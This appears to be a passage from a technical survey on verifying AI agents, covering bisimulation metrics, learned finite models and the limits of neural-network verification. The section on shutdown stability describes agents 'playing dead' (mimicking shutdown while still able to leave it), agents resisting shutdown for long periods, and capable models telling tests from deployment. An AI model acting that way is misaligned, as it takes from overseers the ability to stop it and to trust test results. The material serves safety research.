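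Each world model has a memory state s. When the agent takes action a, the model produces an outcome y and a new state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). Merging bisimilar states leaves the model's interface unchanged, but doesn't always give the smallest model with that interface.

For example, suppose a robot handles four kinds of parcel.

| Kind | Weight | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | light | sturdy |
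| B | heavy | sturdy |
| C | heavy | fragile |
| D | light | fragile |

The robot knows the kind of the current parcel and can either weigh it or check its contents. It then gets the result and a new parcel of a random kind. The obvious model has four states, one for each kind. No two are bisimilar, because any two kinds differ on at least one test. No ordinary model with three states has the same interface, because each kind determines the results of both tests and so needs its own state.

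A three-state model is possible if "probabilities" can be negative. Kind D can then be represented as A − B + C, which correctly gives a 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 chance that D is heavy and a 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 chance that it is fragile. Rosas and colleagues prove that models with negative "probabilities" can always be reduced to the smallest number of states. They know of no general algorithm that finds the minimum for ordinary models.

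The smaller model is harder to interpret because it can assign state B a probability of −1, so a developer can't sample a history of its states to see what happened in the simulated world. The probabilities of outcomes are still between 0 and 1, so a program can generate outcomes from them. But the program has to store three real numbers instead of the name of one of four parcels, so having fewer states doesn't necessarily save memory.

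#### What an agent could work out

Some world models contain facts that no agent could infer with certainty from its history. Suppose a warehouse is permanently busy or permanently quiet, with equal probability. In a busy warehouse, the robot meets a person on 90% of its trips, and in a quiet one on 10%. Two states are enough to simulate this, but the robot never learns for certain which state it is in.

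A predictive world model uses only information from past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface has a unique smallest predictive model, called the ε-transducer. It merges two histories exactly when they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does. Merging all bisimilar states in any predictive model produces the ε-transducer.

The ε-transducer can be much larger than a model that uses hidden facts. The odds that the warehouse is busy are 9ᵏ to 1, where k is the number of trips with a person minus the number without. Each value of k gives a different prediction, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states. A developer who only wants to run the test can use the two-state model, but the ε-transducer shows what the robot could have learned from its experience.

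#### Running the world backwards

Developers may want to trace the causes of a simulated accident by running the model backwards. Rosas and colleagues show that this is possible if and only if the next state and the current action determine the probabilities of the current state, with no further information from the agent's other actions. This condition fails if a robot chooses between two aisles and then crashes, and the model has only one crash state. The last action, "drive", doesn't show which aisle the robot was in, but the action before it does. Giving each aisle its own crash state solves the problem but makes the model larger. If a model can't run backwards, developers can still calculate how likely each starting state was, given everything that happened afterwards.

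#### Smaller agents and smaller parts

A model that works for every possible agent may be more detailed than a particular agent needs. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) considers agents with a limited number of memory states and steps. For any fixed family of such agents, there is a unique smallest quotient of the model that merges histories none of them can distinguish. The guarantee doesn't extend to agents with more memory. The experiments use small standard planning problems.

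*From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops algorithms for another option, dividing this type of world model into interpretable modules. If a warehouse has ten independent aisles with five states each, a single model needs almost 10 million states, but ten modules need only 50 in total.

#### Harm that the agent doesn't observe

The interface includes only what reaches the agent, so a minimal model may leave out harm that the agent can't detect. If the robot has no bump sensor and a light collision affects nothing it observes later, the smallest model can merge the "collision" and "no collision" states. The robot will behave exactly as it would in the original environment, but a test in that model can't show whether the robot hurt anyone.

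Nixon finds a similar problem in a standard puzzle called Tiger, in which an agent has to open one of two doors and loses 100 points if a tiger is behind it. The exact guarantee covers only scores that depend on what the agent observes and does. The tiger's position is hidden, so only an approximate bound applies, and it is too loose to be informative for this puzzle. Developers can avoid the problem by counting collisions as part of the outcome when they shrink the model, then hiding that part from the agent during the test.

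## Approximate bisimulation and distances between models

The exact quotients of the previous section merge only states that match perfectly. In models with probabilities, the standard for a perfect match is probabilistic bisimulation, an equivalence relation on the states of a Markov decision process that Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced around 1990. Related states must have the same labels and rewards, and every action must give them the same probability of moving into each class of related states. This condition separates a state with a collision risk of 1/2 from one with a risk of 2/3, which plain bisimulation cannot do.

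Bisimulation also separates agents whose risks hardly differ. An agent that never collides is not bisimilar to one that collides with a fixed probability at every step, even if that probability is one in a trillion. Learned models make the problem worse because their probabilities are estimated from finite data, and two states with identical true probabilities will almost never get identical estimates. Mardare, Cardelli and Larsen (2012), in *Continuous Markovian Logics*, call bisimulation "too strict for applications" for this reason. Josée Desharnais and colleagues started a theory that replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a number for how differently they behave.

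### Defining the distance

Two states can differ in their immediate rewards and in where they lead. Comparing where they lead means comparing two probability distributions, and the usual tool is the Wasserstein distance. We can picture each distribution as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, spread over the states. Moving weight w from state u to state v costs w · d(u, v), where d is the distance between states. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

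W_d(P, Q) = min Σ λ(u, v) · d(u, v).

Here λ(u, v) is the weight moved from u to v, and the minimum is over all plans λ that turn P into Q.

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup used this idea in 2004 to define a bisimulation metric for Markov decision processes. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, state it as the smallest distance that satisfies

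d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state, and c_R and c_T are positive weights that sum to 1. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. This version compares rewards rather than labels, but a reward of 1 can stand for a label such as "collision".

The definition is a fixed-point equation because d appears on both sides. To compute d, an algorithm sets every distance to 0, evaluates the right-hand side, and repeats with the new distances. The first round compares only immediate rewards, and each later round includes one more future step. The distances converge because every round multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T, which is less than 1.

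### Two agents at a distance of 0.09

Agent A has a single state a, which leads back to itself. Agent B starts in state b. From b, it moves to a collision state x with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays in b. State x leads only to itself and has reward 1, while a and b have reward 0. Each state has one action. The discount factor γ, which makes each later step count for less, is 0.99, and the weights are c_T = 0.99 and c_R = 0.01.

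States a and x differ in reward at every step, so d(a, x) = 0.01 + 0.99 · d(a, x), which gives d(a, x) = 1. States a and b have the same reward, so only the Wasserstein term counts. All of A's weight is on a, and the only possible plan moves 0.999 of it to b and 0.001 to x. Therefore

d(a, b) = 0.99 · (0.999 · d(a, b) + 0.001 · 1),

and d(a, b) = 0.00099 / 0.01099, or about 0.09.

B's chance of avoiding a collision for n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. B therefore eventually collides with probability 1, whereas A collides with probability 0.

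The two results are consistent because the distance is a discounted probability. A collision at step n counts for only 0.99ⁿ, and averaging this weight over B's runs also gives 0.00099 / 0.01099. Equivalently, if every run has a 1% chance of ending before each step, 0.09 is the chance that B collides before the run ends. This chance is low because such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, while B takes 1,000 steps on average to collide.

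The distance depends heavily on the discount. It is about 0.009 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.91 with γ = 0.9999. Removing the discount brings back the original problem. If states with different labels are 1 apart, then d(a, b) = 0.999 · d(a, b) + 0.001, so the distance is 1. It would still be 1 if B's collision probability were one in a trillion.

### A bound on discounted value

The value V(s) of a state is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there. If c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ, then

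|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − γ).

To prove this, let Vₙ be the best value over n steps, with V₀ = 0 everywhere. Suppose that (1 − γ)Vₙ never differs between two states by more than their distance. Any plan that turns P(s, a) into P(t, a) then changes the expected value of (1 − γ)Vₙ by at most the cost of the plan, and the cheapest plan costs W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)). With one more step, (1 − γ)Vₙ₊₁ differs between s and t by at most

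maxₐ [ (1 − γ) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ],

which is d(s, t). The claim therefore holds for every n, and Vₙ approaches V as n grows.

The bound is exact for the two agents. A's value is 0, and B's is 0.0901 / 0.01, or about 9, out of a possible 100. The same argument works for one fixed policy if we replace the maximum over actions with the policy's average reward and its average transition probabilities.

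### Safety claims that follow from a small distance

Since A never collides, B's discounted collision probability is at most d, the distance between A and B. A collision within n steps has a weight of at least γⁿ, so B's probability of colliding within n steps is at most d/γⁿ.

| Steps | B's actual risk of collision | Upper limit from the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 24.6% |
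| 200 | 18.1% | 67.2% |
| 500 | 39.4% | none |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | none |

A small distance can therefore support a claim with a deadline, such as a PCTL formula that limits the risk within a given number of steps. To prove a risk below 1% over 100 steps, the distance must be below about 0.0037. For 240 steps or more, a distance of 0.09 gives no limit on the risk.

G ¬collision doesn't transfer from A to B at any positive distance, because A satisfies the formula and B violates it however small B's collision probability is. "Eventually" formulas don't transfer either. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean danger. The general definition takes the maximum over all actions, so two states can be far apart because of an action the policy never chooses.

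### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

Ordinary bisimulation has a matching logic, and so does the metric. Its formulas have a value between 0 and 1 at each state instead of being true or false. Luckhardt, Beohar and Kupke (2025), in *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces*, define the values as follows, for a fixed weight c and rewards between 0 and 1:

- ⊤ always has the value 1.
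- ¬φ has the value 1 − φ.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values.
- φ + r and φ − r shift the value by a constant r, with cut-offs at 1 and 0.
- ◇ₐφ has the value c · (expected value of φ after action a) + (1 − c) · (reward for a).

The logical distance between two states is the supremum of their disagreement over all formulas. There may be no single formula that reaches it.

A and B show how this works. The formula ¬⊤ always has the value 0, and prefixing it with n copies of ◇ gives a formula that adds up discounted rewards over n steps. The longer formula's value at a is 0 for every n. At b it is about 0.025 for n = 100 and about 0.087 for n = 500, and approaches the bisimulation distance, 0.0901, as n grows.

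A formula's values at two states differ by at most the bisimulation distance between those states. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Subtracting from 1, taking a minimum and shifting by a constant never increase the difference between two values, and the ◇ case follows from the definition of the metric, as the value bound does. Designers can add other operators that never increase the difference, but an operator that doubles a value would break the theorem.

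The converse is that formulas can come as close to the bisimulation distance as we like. Its proof uses Leonid Kantorovich's discovery that the Wasserstein distance also equals the largest difference in expected value, E_P[f] − E_Q[f], over all functions f whose values at any two states differ by at most the distance between those states. If formulas can approximate the best f, then we can measure how far apart the two distributions are by putting ◇ in front of those formulas.

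Luckhardt and colleagues prove both directions for continuous state spaces, where a state can have infinitely many successors. Their main assumptions are:

- The state space is "analytic". This class includes the real line, spaces of real-valued vectors, and all their Borel subsets, so it covers ordinary sensor readings and hidden states.
- The set of actions is countable. A steering angle that can take any real value doesn't qualify unless the designer divides the range into steps.
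- For the converse, the map from each state to the values of all formulas there must meet a measurability condition.

Ferns and colleagues' earlier definition for continuous spaces also required a suitable topology on the states, but the new one does not. The theorem is about what formulas can express and does not give a method for computing the distance for a particular neural agent.

Mardare and colleagues measure the distance between a system and a formula instead, as the distance from the system to the set of systems that satisfy the formula. They work in continuous time, where transitions have rates instead of probabilities per step. Their distance between two formulas φ and φ′ is the largest difference that any system P can have in its distances to them. It follows that

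d(P, φ) ≤ d(P, φ′) + d(φ, φ′).

Engineers who know how close an agent is to satisfying one limit on its collision rate can use this inequality to bound how close it is to satisfying a slightly different limit. If d(φ, φ′) is too hard to compute, they can take the largest difference over a certain finite set of systems and add an error term, which shrinks as the set becomes more detailed.

### Distilling a policy into a finite model

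Computing the metric directly is rarely possible for a neural agent, because its states contain real numbers and its environment may exist only as a simulator. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learn a small finite model of the environment together with a new policy, then bound how far the model is from the environment.

An encoder network turns each environment state into a string of bits, called a latent state. Some of these bits are copies of the labels, so the encoder cannot mislabel a state. Other networks learn the reward in each latent state and the probabilities of the next latent state. A latent policy chooses actions based on the latent state alone.

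The training data come from running the original policy. Training penalizes four kinds of error: poor reconstruction of the original states and actions from the bits, wrong rewards, wrong probabilities for the next latent state, and a difference between the situations the original and latent policies reach in the long run. The last penalty makes the latent policy imitate the original, a process known as distillation. Two of the penalties are Wasserstein distances, and training estimates them with additional networks that serve as f in Kantorovich's description.

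A latent state has many bits, and predicting them independently can give the wrong next-state probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a "goal" bit and an "unsafe" bit are each 1 with probability 1/2 at the next step, but never both at once. Independent predictions would give a probability of 1/4 to a state that is both the goal and unsafe. Delgrange and colleagues avoid this by predicting each bit from the bits already predicted for that state.

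A model checker can then analyze the latent model, which has finitely many states. The result applies to the distilled policy, so engineers have to deploy that policy rather than the original network.

#### Bounding the distance

The bound depends on two average errors. L_R is the average difference between the true reward and the latent model's reward. L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of the next latent state and the predicted one. If the distance between any two different latent states is 1, L_P is the average share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong latent states. Both averages cover the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run.

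Let D be the average distance between an environment state and its latent state. One step contributes at most L_R + γL_P. The remaining difference lies in the next states, whose average distance is again D, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. So D ≤ L_R + γL_P + γD, which gives

D ≤ (L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

A related bound covers two environment states that share a latent state, but it grows as the agent visits those states less often. Both bounds assume that the agent keeps returning to every part of the environment. An irreversible collision would violate this assumption, but the simulated tasks satisfy it because a new episode starts after each failure.

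The method estimates the errors L_R and L_P from sampled transitions and gives upper bounds on them that hold with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, even though the analysis of the latent model is exact.

#### Results

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The bounds in this table follow from their reported errors.

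| Task | Latent states | L_P | Bound on D | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so bounds between 15 and 68 give no information about how often the real agent fails. A bound of 0.1 would require errors about 150 to 680 times smaller.

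The models may be much better than these bounds suggest. The distilled policy's total discounted reward from the start differed between the environment and the latent model by only 0.04 to 4.3. If the rewards have the scale the theory assumes, the difference could have been as large as 100. However, a model can predict average reward well and still be wrong about rare failures.

The discount also lowers the failure probabilities in the last column, so the agents may be less safe than they look. For MountainCar and Acrobot, failure means the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal. If an episode lasts 500 steps, even a certain failure has a discounted probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Acrobot's 0.002 therefore doesn't by itself show that failure is rare.

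The method worked well for making compact policies. It distilled policies up to ten times faster than the same group's earlier method, and the distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for some robotics simulations, were harder to distill.

### Verifying a world model during learning

The average error can be small even when the error in a rarely visited place is large. Suppose a delivery agent uses a shortcut in 0.1% of its steps. Even if the model is completely wrong about the shortcut, that error adds at most 0.001 to L_P. If the agent then learns to use the shortcut on every trip, the old estimate no longer applies.

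Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a similar case where a learned model predicts that a shortcut is safe because the agent has never met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange argues that current error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and proposes updating them throughout learning. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the agent had enough data, and could reject a policy update or direct exploration towards the uncertain area. One possible basis is safe policy improvement, which keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them.

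The proposal also covers new situations. If a corridor is blocked, for example, a language model revises the specification and describes the changed warehouse in a small program that a probabilistic model checker can read. The model checker looks for counterexamples, and the language model uses them to revise the program.

Delgrange recommends discounted logics for the specifications because learning to satisfy LTL formulas is intractable in general. In the earlier example of agents A and B, if B has a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding at each step, a learner needs around a billion steps to notice any difference from A, yet B eventually collides with probability 1. With a discount of 0.99, the agents are only about 0.0000001 apart, so the learner can ignore the difference. The drawback is that a discounted specification puts almost no weight on the distant future.

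The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments with the combined system. Its verifier would need much tighter error estimates than those available in 2023. A verifier that required a bound below 0.1, for example, would have rejected all five models in the table.

### When shutdown behavior survives a small change

Engineers may also want to know whether an agent that lets people switch it off will still do so in a slightly different environment. Gunter and colleagues represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave, and study how small changes affect whether and when the agent reaches them.

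Discounting is also a problem for shutdown. If we read "collision" as "shutdown" in the earlier example, A never shuts down and B always does eventually, although the distance between them is only 0.09. Adding a small chance of shutdown to every step of any model makes eventual shutdown certain, but the agent can resist for a very long time first. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts such an agent as safe.

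#### Near-optimal policies

Their first theorem compares two models by pairing each state in either model with the closest state in the other. The distance between the models is the largest distance within any of these pairs. A policy is within ε of optimal if its value from every starting state is less than ε below the optimal value.

Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in a given model shuts down within N steps on average. By the theorem, there is then some δ > 0 such that, in any model less than δ away, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided that the new model's shutdown states are all more than √δ away from its other states.

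The isolation condition excludes what the paper calls "playing dead", where an agent is in a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but can still leave it. For example, the agent might collect almost no reward and stay there, except that one action gives it a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this state's distance from real shutdown is at most about 0.0001, but an agent that keeps choosing the action leaves after a million steps on average.

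In the paper's formal example, every transition that used to lead to shutdown leads to this imitation instead. The two models are very close, but no policy in the new one, near-optimal or otherwise, can ever shut down, because no transition leads to real shutdown. The example therefore resembles a faulty off switch more than an agent that avoids a working one, although the optimal policy does take advantage of the fault by leaving.

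The theorem is difficult to apply. It doesn't give the size of δ, which Gunter and colleagues warn may be tiny. Checking the condition also requires the distances between states, and in the worst case the time to compute them grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states.

#### Fixed policies, including language models

The second theorem applies to one fixed policy and needs no reward function. For a language model, the actions are tokens, and each state combines the network's internal representation of its input with facts about the world that the network can't observe. A small change may alter the transition probabilities or shift the representations slightly, as when users word their requests differently.

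Under such changes, the probability of eventually shutting down can jump up but can't suddenly drop. For small enough changes, the drop is less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of shutdown states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. It is close to 1 if shutdown tends to take a long time. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 6 for an agent that shuts down with probability 1/2 at each step (λ = 0.5) and about a million for an agent that shuts down with probability 0.001 at each step (λ = 0.999).

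Playing dead isn't a small change in this setting, because the size of a change is based on the sum of the differences in individual transition probabilities. Redirecting a transition from shutdown to a state that imitates it therefore counts in full, however similar the two states are.

For language models, the main problem is how large the formula can make a change appear. It multiplies the total shift in the representations by the number of states, which can be extremely large, and by a limit on how sharply the network's output can respond to a shift. A slight rewording could therefore count as an enormous change. Gunter and colleagues add that a more capable model will better distinguish tests from real use, so its representations of the two will lie further apart and the bound will weaken. Engineers can at least measure that separation directly.

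## Where neural agents depart from the assumptions of Kripke models

The shutdown theorem for fixed policies describes a language model by transition probabilities between states. To use it, engineers have to know the states, which of them count as shutdown and how likely each transition is. Every method so far has needed similar information. The designers of the five-state delivery robot could write it down. A neural agent comes only with weights and a program that runs them, so someone has to derive the states, labels and transitions from these.

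### Which hidden states can occur

In a recurrent policy, most of the conceivable hidden states never occur, because no sequence of observations produces them. Suppose a robot's memory has one entry that is 1 if the operator's last instruction granted permission to enter an aisle, and another that is 1 if it revoked permission. After either instruction, the entries are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A verifier that tracks each entry with a separate interval must also consider (1, 1), where the last instruction both granted and revoked permission. If the policy would make the robot enter the aisle in that state, the verifier reports a violation that can't happen.

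Marzari and colleagues call a hidden state feasible if some real history leads to it, and they point out that the standard methods can't distinguish feasible hidden states from infeasible ones. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained small recurrent policies to cross grids with obstacles and estimated the share of hidden states in which the policy picks an action that leads to a collision.

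| Grid | Numbers in memory | All hidden states | Feasible ones, by solver | Feasible ones, by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% | 1.42% ± 1.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | timed out | 0.79% ± 2.61 |

On the smallest grid, about an eighth of the sampled hidden states were feasible, meaning that the policy could produce them. By these figures, fewer than 1 in 100 of the apparent violations on that grid came from a feasible state.

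Counting the feasible violations exactly is #P-hard, so Marzari and Marchesini estimate them. During training, they record each hidden state together with the environment state in which it occurred. A classifier learns from these records which hidden states are feasible in which situations. The method then samples hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts and counts the violations among them. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) accepted samples are enough to bring the sampling error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, that is about 10,400 samples. The sampling takes a fraction of a second, whereas the solver took almost four minutes on the smallest grid.

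This repair cannot establish that violations never occur. For the largest grid, the result is compatible with a violation rate of zero and with one above 3%. The method also gives every feasible hidden state the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs. The classifier learned which states are feasible from the histories seen in training, so the estimate may not apply to a building where the robot has different experiences.

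The stated margin may also be too small if the classifier is less accurate than the ones in the experiment. In the proof, a classifier error of 1% adds 1 percentage point to the margin. But if seven-eighths of the samples are infeasible and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of those, infeasible samples make up about 6.5% of the states it accepts. On the smallest grid, the classifier's measured error was 0.03%, so the effect there was probably slight.

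### What counts as a person

In the robot's structure, "person" is true at P and false everywhere else. But a camera gives the network a grid of pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a person is in the aisle. People may even disagree about someone half hidden by a shelf.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a case where labels are easy to define. The oldest benchmark in the field is an aircraft controller whose inputs are five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. One property requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". Engineers can write that condition as limits on the inputs, because the inputs are the quantities it refers to. For images, they usually settle for small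 regions around each training image, since the set of images the network will receive in use has no precise mathematical definition. A proof about those regions doesn't cover an image of a person who looks unlike anyone in the training set.

The difficulty also arises in simpler systems, because networks rarely take their inputs in ordinary units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the distance between properties of the problem and properties of the network's inputs the "embedding gap". In their example, a car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a cross-wind. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading x′, and outputs a change in velocity c. The requirement on the network is that

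|c + 2x − x′| < 1.25 whenever |x| and |x′| are at most 3.25.

The quantity 2x − x′ is the car's next position if it moves as far as it did in the last step. Sensor errors can change this by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind by up to 1. The car's true next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is below 3.25, so the same argument applies to the following step.

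The network's inputs, however, run from 0 to 1. A reading x enters as x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x′ as x₁ = (x′ + 4)/8, so a solver has to search for violations such as

16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75, with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

Few road engineers would recognise this as a rule about staying on the road, and a mistake in the conversion would be hard to spot. The Vehicle tool lets engineers write the requirement in metres, then produces both the solver's query and a statement that a proof assistant can use in the argument about the car.

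The conversion works because (x + 4)/8 is a simple formula. For a camera, the formula would have to give the image that each possible scene produces. Hosseini and colleagues also need such a mapping. Their labels are linear inequalities about the environment's state, so "a person is within 2 metres" has a definite meaning, but the model must then include an observation function that turns positions into what the camera sees.

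Engineers can also train a second network to detect people and use its output as the label. Every state then has a definite label, but the proof shows only that the robot halts whenever the detector reports a person. The structure has no label for a person the detector misses, and only testing can show how often that happens.

### Environments that change

Most verification methods assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated. Marzari and colleagues list three ways real environments break this assumption: the model may be wrong, disturbances may occur, and the dynamics may change over time.

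The usual fix for the first two is a set-valued transition relation, which allows several next states, with the environment determining which one occurs, as in the models of Hosseini and colleagues. The delivery robot's model, for example, leaves out people who step into a clear aisle after the robot has started. Adding an arrow from C to X under "drive" covers them, but then every policy that drives in C violates G ¬collision, and only a policy that always halts satisfies it. To prove that a useful policy is safe, the designers have to specify when people can step out, for example only from the ends of the aisle, which requires more states and facts about the warehouse.

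Even a set-valued transition relation stays the same throughout a run, so modelling dynamics that change over time requires adding whatever drives the change to the state. If the workers notice that the robot always halts and start to walk in front of it, what can happen next depends on their habits, so the state has to include those habits. If the agent keeps training after deployment, the state also has to include its weights. Marzari and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee should concern the policy alone, the policy in one environment or the policy in a set of environments.

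### A context as a state

The arrows from a Kripke state depend only on that state, so the state has to contain everything that affects the next step. For a language model, this means the whole context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) both describe language models as finite Markov chains, systems in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. In the 2026 paper, a state is a window of K tokens, padded with a special symbol if the text is shorter. Each state has at most one successor for every possible next token.

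A model with 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 100,000 positions has 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, most of them gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates the number of plausible contexts as roughly T · bᴷ⁻¹, where T is the number of tokens, K is the context length and b is the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. Even with b = 10, this is about 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁴. A safety proof must also cover the implausible contexts, because a web page or a hostile user can give the agent any string.

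While the context window is filling up, every token makes the context longer, so a run never returns to an earlier state and lasso search finds no loops. Once the window is full, a state recurs only if the last 100,000 tokens recur in the same order. If the agent can write files and read them later, the state must also include those files, because the context alone no longer determines what happens next.

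Engineers can make the model smaller by replacing the context with a few facts about it, such as whether the agent has permission to enter an aisle. But two contexts that share these facts may lead to different actions, in which case the smaller model needs a transition for each. To leave out a transition, engineers must prove that no context with those facts produces that action, which means verifying the transformer on all such contexts.

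### Rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network's numbers as real numbers. Under this assumption, G (m > 0) is true for the memory m that starts at 1 and halves at every step. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the 150th halving rounds to 0 and the formula is false.

Rounding also makes a network's output depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because adding 1 to 2⁵³ has no effect, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a deployed network adds its terms can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that bound propagation along one order can miss outputs that another order produces. Its experiments used networks built to be sensitive to precision or order. One design classified 98.11% of test images correctly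 at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and none of the verifiers tested detected the difference. In ordinary networks, which aren't built this way, rounding probably changes decisions only when two actions have almost equal scores.

The order can even vary between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) attributes this partly to scheduling and to software that merges several operations into one. The same observation can then lead to either of two actions, so the policy is no longer a function. The structure needs an arrow for each action, as it would for a policy that picks actions at random.

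Bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the execution environment is deterministic and the verifier exactly matches its order of operations, precision and rounding. The proof then applies only to that combination of hardware, software and settings, and *TAO* notes that libraries with reproducible results are slower and take more engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound.

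Engineers can also verify the program that runs a network instead of the network's mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with general software verifiers on 912 problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 right, 69 wrong and no verdict on the rest. In the same setting, ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 131 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 781.

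### Is the mismatch only one of size and labels?

A computer scientist might answer that a network on a digital computer already is a finite Kripke structure. If a recurrent network's memory holds D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2ᵏᴰ hidden states, and a fixed program computes the next state from the current one and the input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states as a proposition that every such network is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. A transformer with a maximum context length also has finitely many contexts. On this view, neural agents differ from the delivery robot only in how many states they have and how hard those states are to label.

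The answer is convincing for hidden states, contexts and arithmetic. Infeasible hidden states are unreachable states in the model. Rounding is no longer an error, because the transitions are defined by what the machine computes. The undecidability results don't apply either, because they assume unlimited precision.

The number of states is still a serious obstacle, and faster computers won't remove it. The smallest recurrent policy in the grid experiment has four 32-bit memory entries, which allow 2¹²⁸ hidden states, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Transformers can represent even larger state spaces compactly. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that some hard-attention transformers of size polynomial in N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. They also prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input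 is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case this decision requires memory exponential in the network's size.

Fixing the maximum context at K tokens lowers the worst-case complexity. A violating input then has at most K tokens and can be checked by running the network, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Trained networks may also be more regular than the worst case and could have few states left after bisimilar ones are merged, but no theorem guarantees that training produces such a network.

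The answer is weaker on labels and transitions, because the finite structure represents the agent's bits, while "collision" is a fact about the warehouse. Designers could add an environment that may return any sensor reading at any time. This environment is finite and requires no knowledge of the world, and every LTL formula proved in it also holds in the real environment. But the formulas can refer only to readings and actions, as in "after any reading in this set, the robot halts". To show that "the robot never hits anyone", engineers also need evidence about cameras and people that computation on the agent's bits cannot supply.

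A hand-written controller with a camera also has this gap, and its engineers have to argue that its readings match the world. The problem is more common with neural networks because people tend to use them where nobody can write down what the inputs mean.

### Extracting an automaton

If a recurrent network implements a finite automaton, researchers can try to recover a small version of that automaton. The procedure in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts with the initial hidden state, feeds in each possible input symbol and records the resulting hidden states. It repeats this from each new hidden state until no more appear. Two input sequences that lead to exactly the same hidden state share one state of the automaton, because the network will process any further input the same way after either sequence.

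For example, a robot's network might have a single memory value, h. A revocation sets h to 1, a grant sets it to 0, and an idle step leaves it unchanged. The robot enters the aisle only if h is below ½. Starting from h = 1, the procedure finds two states, h = 1 and h = 0, and the automaton shows that the robot never enters the aisle between a revocation and the next grant.

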